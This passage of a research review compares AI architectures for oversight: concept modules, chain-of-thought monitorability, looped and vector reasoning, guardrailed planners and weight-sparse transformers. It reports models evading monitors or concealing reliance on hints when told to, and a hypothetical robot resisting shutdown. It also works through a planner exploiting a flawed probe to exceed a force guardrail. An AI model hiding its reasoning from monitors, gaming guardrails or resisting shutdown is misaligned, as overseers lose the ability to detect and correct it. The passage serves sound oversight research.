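The predictions give no sign that left-to-right models make worse use of named concepts, since predicted alignment is slightly higher for the autoregressive design (4.20) than for the diffusion design (3.87). But the difference is too uncertain to support a ranking. The fitted curves explain only 56 per cent of the variation in alignment among the small autoregressive models and 64 per cent among the small diffusion models, and the predictions extend them to about 250 times the largest compute budget in the fit. The autoregressive prediction also can't be checked against a full-size model. Madsen and colleagues set out to measure how the module affects each design, and they do not rank the two.

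The concept and independence losses improved mainly with model size, while alignment improved mainly with the amount of training text. No single split of a compute budget between the two would therefore be best for all four measures.

Even a poor model would have a small concept loss, because the loss averages over all 33,732 named concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If each passage contained ten of them, a model that gave every concept a fixed probability of 10/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.003, regardless of the text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a more informative result, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting named concepts in unseen text (50 per cent is chance).

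An alignment of 3.77 means a concept's most promoted tokens mostly match its name, with some noise. After instruction tuning, alignment rose slightly to 3.81 and contribution rose to 0.893. But the independence loss nearly doubled to 2.86, which means the named and unnamed parts had become harder to separate.

### How much passes through named concepts?

The 0.876 contribution combines named and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs likewise reports that over 84 per cent comes from the whole concept module. The named share matters more to a reader who wants to understand an answer.

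The only available estimate is much lower. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the February 2026 base model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that named concepts accounted for 7 to 18 per cent at each token. This is weak evidence because it comes from one sentence and Morishige does not explain how the share was calculated. The concepts also varied in how well they fit the words. The strongest concept at "popular" promoted the words "popular" and "famous", but the strongest at "Python" promoted programming terms such as "TypeInfo".

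If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the module's output still needs interpreting after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) interprets unnamed concepts by listing the tokens each one promotes and looking for a theme. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, or words for "you" in six languages. But most unnamed concepts scored between about 0.20 and 0.30 on an automatic measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones. A language model rated the two groups similarly clear and useful, though its ratings were based on the concepts' top tokens and the labels already assigned to them. Names found in this way need the same causal tests as the names given to sparse autoencoder features.

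The contribution measure can also exaggerate the role of concepts. Its formula is

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

Suppose the named concepts add 6 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The score is 11/12, or about 0.92, although the named and unnamed concepts together add only 1, the same as the remainder. Removing the remainder would halve the logit, from 2 to 1.

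The measure also uses one token's logit in isolation, but probabilities depend on differences between logits. A concept that added 5 to every token's logit would increase the contribution score without changing any probability. The measured 0.876 means that the remainder is usually small compared with the two concept terms, not that concepts determine 87.6 per cent of the model's choices.

### What the exact split explains

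Madsen and colleagues say that their method attributes each logit to concepts without approximation. This is true of the last linear step. But the remainder is defined as h − k − u, so when it is included, the three parts add up to h and the module passes on exactly the vector it received. The module therefore isn't a strict bottleneck, since information that fits neither set of concepts can still get through.

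Anyone could write an exact split of this kind for an ordinary transformer by choosing some vectors, giving them any scores and calling the rest a remainder. Steerling's advantage has to come from training, which ties the named vectors to labels and encourages a small remainder. The module also randomly drops the remainder during training, so the network has to learn to predict without it.

There can also be more than one way to split an activation exactly into concepts. In two dimensions, the vector (2, 2) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), but it also equals 2 × (1, 1), which uses a different concept. Steerling has 134,928 concept vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many combinations can produce the same activation. The labels and losses used in training determine which combination the model uses, and the fact that it adds up exactly doesn't show that its concepts are the right ones.

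The split also leaves the transformer below it unexplained. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module might show that a concept for Texas raised the logit of "Austin", but it would not show how earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas, the kind of step circuit tracing is meant to reveal.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee covers particular kinds of explanation, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They think the main advantage is that the concepts are part of the computation and have fixed names before training begins, whereas sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can find different features. Someone can also change a concept's score in the module and know in advance how every logit will move, provided the remainder stays fixed. If the module recalculated the remainder after the edit,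 it would restore exactly what the edit removed.

Ismail and colleagues' original design had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through the two sets of concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this design on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 0.31 without the remainder and 0.36 with it, so they kept the remainder. But according to Guide Labs, deleting it from the trained 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since the remainder may help during training even if removing it afterwards makes little difference.

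### Steering through the module

Madsen and colleagues used steering to test whether the named variables allow control over whole passages. They added a concept's vector to the activations in several transformer layers while the model continued a fixed opening. A language model then gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

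| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the first stage of training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The first three rows use the same model. Steering it produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the module's score stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the concept's vector. The module uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another to write it into the output, so adding the output vector doesn't necessarily trigger the detector. The researchers attribute the failure to the fact that training never included such additions.

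They therefore added short periods of steering practice to the second stage. One loss trained the model to detect an added concept, and another trained it to raise the probability of words typical of that concept. In two short runs that differed only in this practice, it raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark results almost unchanged. After the full second stage, steering was still only about as good as the earlier prompting result. Naming a variable and calculating its contribution exactly did not guarantee control over the text, and the model had to be trained separately for that control.

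Removing a concept by subtracting its vector caused another problem. Subtraction lowers the logits of words that the concept promotes, but it also raises those of words that the concept normally suppresses. For example, subtracting a concept for academic publishing promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues solved this by changing only the logits that the concept would have raised.

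In Morishige's trial, putting extra weight on a concept for landlord–tenant law made a passage about choosing a flat turn to unpaid rent and eviction. At a weight of 3 or more, the output degenerated into repeated tokens.

### Learned codes without names

Other language models have declared latent variables whose meanings nobody sets in advance. In latent thought models (Kong et al., 2025), each text has its own latent vectors, and a separate group of them guides each layer of an autoregressive transformer. The method fits a distribution over these vectors to each text, for example in 16 optimisation steps, rather than computing them with an encoder. When the researchers tried an encoder, the model suffered severe posterior collapse.

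The transformer can attend to only the previous 256 tokens, so the latent vectors have to carry information over longer distances. Kong and colleagues list main contributions in the model's design, its efficiency, and the quality of its predictions and text. None of these contributions shows that people can interpret individual vectors.

A text model can also move its sequential structure from the tokens into the latent variables. Ruffenach (2025), in *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model*, studied a small variational autoencoder with one latent vector per token. Each vector depends on earlier ones, and the decoder produces all tokens in parallel. Generated texts longer than 2,048 tokens remained stable in this model but fell into loops in a version with independent latent vectors.

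Ruffenach measures how well the latent vectors fit their prior, how similar neighbouring vectors are, and the quality and stability of the text. These measures show that the latent variables have an orderly structure, but not what any of them means.

*Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* provides more direct evidence of readability. It starts with a trained language model that can solve a problem in several ways, and tries to make a latent code z specify which way to use. Linear probes could already read the strategy from the original model's activations, before the code was added.

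Ordinary variational training left z unused because the original model could already produce the same mixture of answers without it. Suppose a model is equally likely to use any of four sorting methods. Encoding the method in z lowers the prediction loss by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, but raises the divergence term by the same amount, so using z does not improve the objective.

The proposed method measures the improvement as a fraction of the original model's loss. It gives extra weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability, which are often the points where a solution commits to one strategy. Across six kinds of algorithmic problem, including sorting, finding a path through a grid and adding long numbers, the resulting codes matched known strategies, even though training never used the strategy labels. The researchers also reused a code from one problem on a related one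 and checked whether the model followed the same strategy. This tests a variable's meaning by changing the variable as well as by reading it.

However, when a single model learned all six kinds of problem, the same region of the latent space could stand for different strategies in different tasks. A linear classifier could separate the strategies only if it was also given the task. The researchers could check the codes because they had designed problems with recognisable strategies. It is still unknown whether the method would find equally readable codes in open-ended reasoning.

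## What the evidence means for choosing safer architectures

A developer who wants an AI system that people can oversee has at least five options. The developer can keep the autoregressive transformer and improve the tools for studying it, add a module of named concepts, switch to masked diffusion, or replace the language model with a system that plans inside a joint-embedding world model. A fifth option is to keep left-to-right prediction but force most of the transformer's weights to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

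| Option | What an overseer could check | Known cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer with better tools | Written reasoning, and whatever the tools find in the activations | Labour and computation for the analysis | Commercial models, including monitors that Anthropic runs in production |
| Concept module | How much each named concept adds to a token's score | A small performance penalty that did not grow with scale | Steerling-8B (8 billion parameters) |
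| Masked diffusion | How the output changes when an input token is missing | Unclear, because comparisons also changed the data or training | Steering tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Planner with a joint-embedding world model | The objective and the predicted result of each plan | Unknown for general-purpose systems | Simulations with up to 4,096 factors, and robot control |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Every connection in a small circuit | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation | Simple Python tasks, with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |

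### Written reasoning as a readable channel

The usual argument for keeping the transformer is practical. The most capable models are transformers, so better tools for interpreting them help with systems that already pose risks. Anthropic's interpretability team set its December 2026 priorities on similar grounds. Another argument, based on the architecture itself, concerns the chain of thought, which is the text that reasoning models write before they answer.

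*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's written reasoning as a set of latent variables. Training rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, much as it shapes activations. But people can read the reasoning, and a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour before the first model acts.

Hard problems force a transformer to do some of its computation through written reasoning. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and it can return to the first layer only through a token that the model writes. In a 100-layer network, any computation that needs more than 100 layers in sequence therefore has to pass through the text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. If the model fed its final activation back as the next input, a vector of 4,096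 16-bit numbers could carry up to 65,536 bits, none of them in words. Written reasoning is thus a discrete bottleneck whose symbols have meanings that people know, because the model was trained on human language.

A masked diffusion model usually passes only its partly completed text from one step to the next, so it has a discrete channel too. But it can fill in the answer before the written reasoning, which makes the text a poorer guide to the order of the computation.

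A model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its answer. The model can reach a conclusion in its activations and then write a different justification or leave out the decisive step. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write it out. Reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour in both cases, but innocent-looking reasoning is evidence of safety only when the model has to write it out to do the task. Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

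This advantage is shrinking. In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to, although OpenAI also found it better aligned overall.

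Models can also do more without writing out their steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Summarising the institute's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

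### Reasoning in vectors

Astra's architecture may have contributed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same block of layers several times before writing a token. Looping makes the computation deeper without adding weights. Ouro-2.6B, an open looped model, has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, so each token gets 192 layers of computation. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

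Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several critics worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might follow its precedent and loop more, until no readable reasoning was left. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

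The available experiments partly support both sides. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave models questions along with a user's correct guess. A monitor then read the reasoning and judged whether the model had relied on the guess. When the researchers told a smaller Ouro model to conceal its use of the guess and doubled its loops from four to eight, the monitorability score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering. The score changed little on five other tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though the models compared had different training data.

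Better prediction can also make a model's reasoning less readable, even without a change of architecture. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Some architectural changes add to the effect. Keeping a standard transformer therefore, at best, slows the loss of readable reasoning.

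Some models go further than looping and replace the written steps with a few vectors. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether other monitors can make up for the lost text. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model to reason in text, in vectors or not at all, and then to exploit hints in the question. Monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the answer. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on datasets the monitors had not trained on.

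| Reasoning | Monitor | Mathematics | Everyday social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Language model reads the reasoning | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Text | Probe on activations | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | Probe on activations | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | Probe on activations | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| None | Probe on activations | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In mathematics, an overseer with access to the activations did nearly as well without the text. Reliance on a hint was also often visible in the text on these problems, because the answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79 per cent of cases where the hint mattered and 4 per cent of the others. Results on the social questions varied much more between models. SIM-CoT trains a decoder to translate its vectors into text, but on the question-answering task the decoder produced only an uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

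The probes learned from labelled examples of the behaviour, which overseers may not have. The language model that read the reasoning needed only a description of what to look for. An overseer who can read written reasoning can also notice problems that nobody had thought to label. Results from a single small model with artificially induced behaviour are weak evidence for giving up written reasoning.

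### Planning against explicit objectives

Yann LeCun argues that fine-tuning cannot make a language model reliably safe, because no set of examples covers every prompt it will receive. LeCun's alternative, "objective-driven AI", would choose its actions by search. An encoder turns observations into a state, a world model predicts the states s₁ to s_T that would follow from a series of actions, and the system picks the series that minimises

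C(s_T) + Σₜ G(sₜ)

The objective C is low when the task is complete. The guardrail objective G is high for states that the designers forbid. Since the guardrail is part of every calculation and users cannot edit it, no prompt could make the system ignore it. An overseer could read both objectives and inspect the predicted outcome before the system acted.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who debated LeCun publicly in 2019, objects that a capable planner will exploit whatever its objectives leave out. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answers that nobody would build a powerful machine with such a simple objective, and that engineers would refine the guardrails as they do for other technology. His answer is most convincing when early failures are small and easy to see.

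Even a correctly written guardrail G works only if the embedding represents the quantity it restricts, because G's only input is the predicted state. The LeJEPA theorem guarantees this only up to a rotation, and the planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues does not cover a limit on one quantity, such as the force of a robot's grip. To set such a limit, the developer first has to find the direction in the embedding that represents force, usually from labelled examples.

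Small errors in that direction matter more in planning than in a probing test. Suppose the true force is z₁, the limit is 1, and the probe reads

0.94z₁ + 0.34z₂

where z₂ is an unrelated factor, such as the height of the arm, and both factors vary independently with variance 1. The reading explains 88 per cent of the variance in force, which would count as a good result in most of the studies above. But at z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −1.3 the guardrail reads 0.97 and permits a force well over the limit. Such states may be rare in the test data. A planner that can finish faster with more force will look for them.

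Developers can also use explicit objectives without a joint-embedding model. A separate monitor can score each action a language model proposes and block the dangerous ones, which gives some of the same protection. The case for the world model is strongest in robotics, where the important quantities are physical and measurable, and weakest for a general assistant, since nobody has a list of the true factors for a negotiation or a piece of software.

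### Making the weights sparse

Weight-sparse transformers keep the prediction order and training objective of ordinary transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections through which to mix unrelated concepts.

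The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss low. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary transformer with similar overall performance. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged task performance, so the models did use it.

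The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict a new failure with a precision that is rare in interpretability research. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, which distinguishes a nested list from a flat one. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look flat. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and ordinary transformers of similar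 ability made the same error.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need too much computation for direct use as leading models. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as for ordinary models of equal ability, and do not expect sparse models to reach the frontier. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

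Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They connect the two with a "bridge", a pair of small trained maps that translate activations between the models. In one test, they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. They propose training a bridge only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception, and using the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The tests so far cover two simple coding tasks in a four-layer network.

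### Concept modules and diffusion

Guide Labs argues for a concept module on the grounds that existing tools explain a model "never trained to make the explanation itself a valid interface". Madsen and colleagues want an overseer to be able to trace a bad output to a concept, retrieve training passages that resemble it, and correct the behaviour by steering, all without retraining. They calculate that the module would hold under 1 per cent of the parameters in a model the size of the leading ones. If the loss in performance stays small, the module takes fewer resources to try than the other architectural changes.

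The module does not require diffusion, so developers need a separate reason to switch to it. Interpretability alone is a weak reason, since developers can also train autoregressive models with masks, and repeated interventions may explain why diffusion models were easier to steer.

### When the dangerous concept is missing

Safety monitoring has to deal with behaviour that nobody anticipated. If a concept library has entries for 80 per cent of dangerous behaviours and a detector catches 95 per cent of those, it misses 24 per cent overall. Even a perfect detector would miss the 20 per cent that have no entry.

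Because Steerling's concept library came from tags on ordinary documents, it probably covers subjects better than intentions. A passage about fraud may get a tag for fraud, but a model deceiving its user may be writing about accounting or the weather. A concept missing from the library can still affect the output through the module's unnamed concepts or its remainder, and someone watching only the named concepts would see nothing unusual.

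A recovery theorem doesn't require a complete list of named factors, but a dangerous factor can violate its assumptions. Klindt and colleagues justify assuming a bell curve partly because quantities with many small causes tend to follow one, but many hazards are either present or absent. Suppose a hazard appears in 1 of every 10,000 frames. A coordinate that represented only that hazard, rescaled to variance 1, would be about −0.01 in almost every frame and about 100 in the rest. LeJEPA penalizes departures from a bell curve, so its training works directly against such a coordinate. The embedding could still contain the hazard in some mixed form, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a linear probe can find it. Factors that change quickly may also be missed, as with the robot's wrist in the earlier experiment, and these include hazards such as a hand reaching into a machine.

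In principle, a researcher could interpret a sparse circuit without a list of concepts by following its connections. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could work out this circuit without examples of the task, but they doubt this for the bracket circuit, whose main parts have 283 connections.

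To test this weakness, researchers could remove every label for a known harmful concept before training a concept module, teach the model behaviour that depends on that concept, and ask auditors who have not been told which concept it is to find the problem. For a world model, they could add a rare hazard to the simulation and check whether the guardrail responds.

### What would justify the cost

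Audits of this kind on matched models would provide the most relevant evidence. Anthropic's test with a hidden motivation shows that such audits are practical. Detecting a rise in the auditors' success rate from 15 to 30 per cent with reasonable confidence would take about 120 independent audits of each architecture. The audits should cover several training runs, because a single run may produce a model that is unusually easy or hard to interpret.

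A fair comparison also has to give both architectures the same compute budget. If a weight-sparse model needs 100 times as much compute as an ordinary one, the ordinary model's auditors should get the difference for analysis. On present evidence, the extra compute rules out sparse models for deployment but not for research, where researchers can study a small model to learn which mechanisms to look for in large ones. A concept module needs so little compute that a modest improvement in audits could justify it, if the improvement extends to concepts missing from the library.

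The comparison should include models under pressure to hide what they are doing. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, extra loops had their clearest effects only when the researchers told the model to conceal its reliance on the guess. Developers should also repeat the test at several model sizes, since a method that works at 1 billion parameters may fail in a model that does more of its reasoning without text.

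Replacing written reasoning with vectors calls for stronger evidence than the other changes, because it removes a check that overseers already use. The developer would need to show that monitors of activations catch at least as much as reading the reasoning does, including behaviour that the monitors' training examples did not cover. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the loss of monitorability before adopting such an architecture and document the decision when they release the model. People on both sides of the Astra dispute had signed their paper (TNW, 2026). Restraint by individual developers may not be enough if unreadable reasoning is cheaper, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, wants a technical standard for the whole industry.
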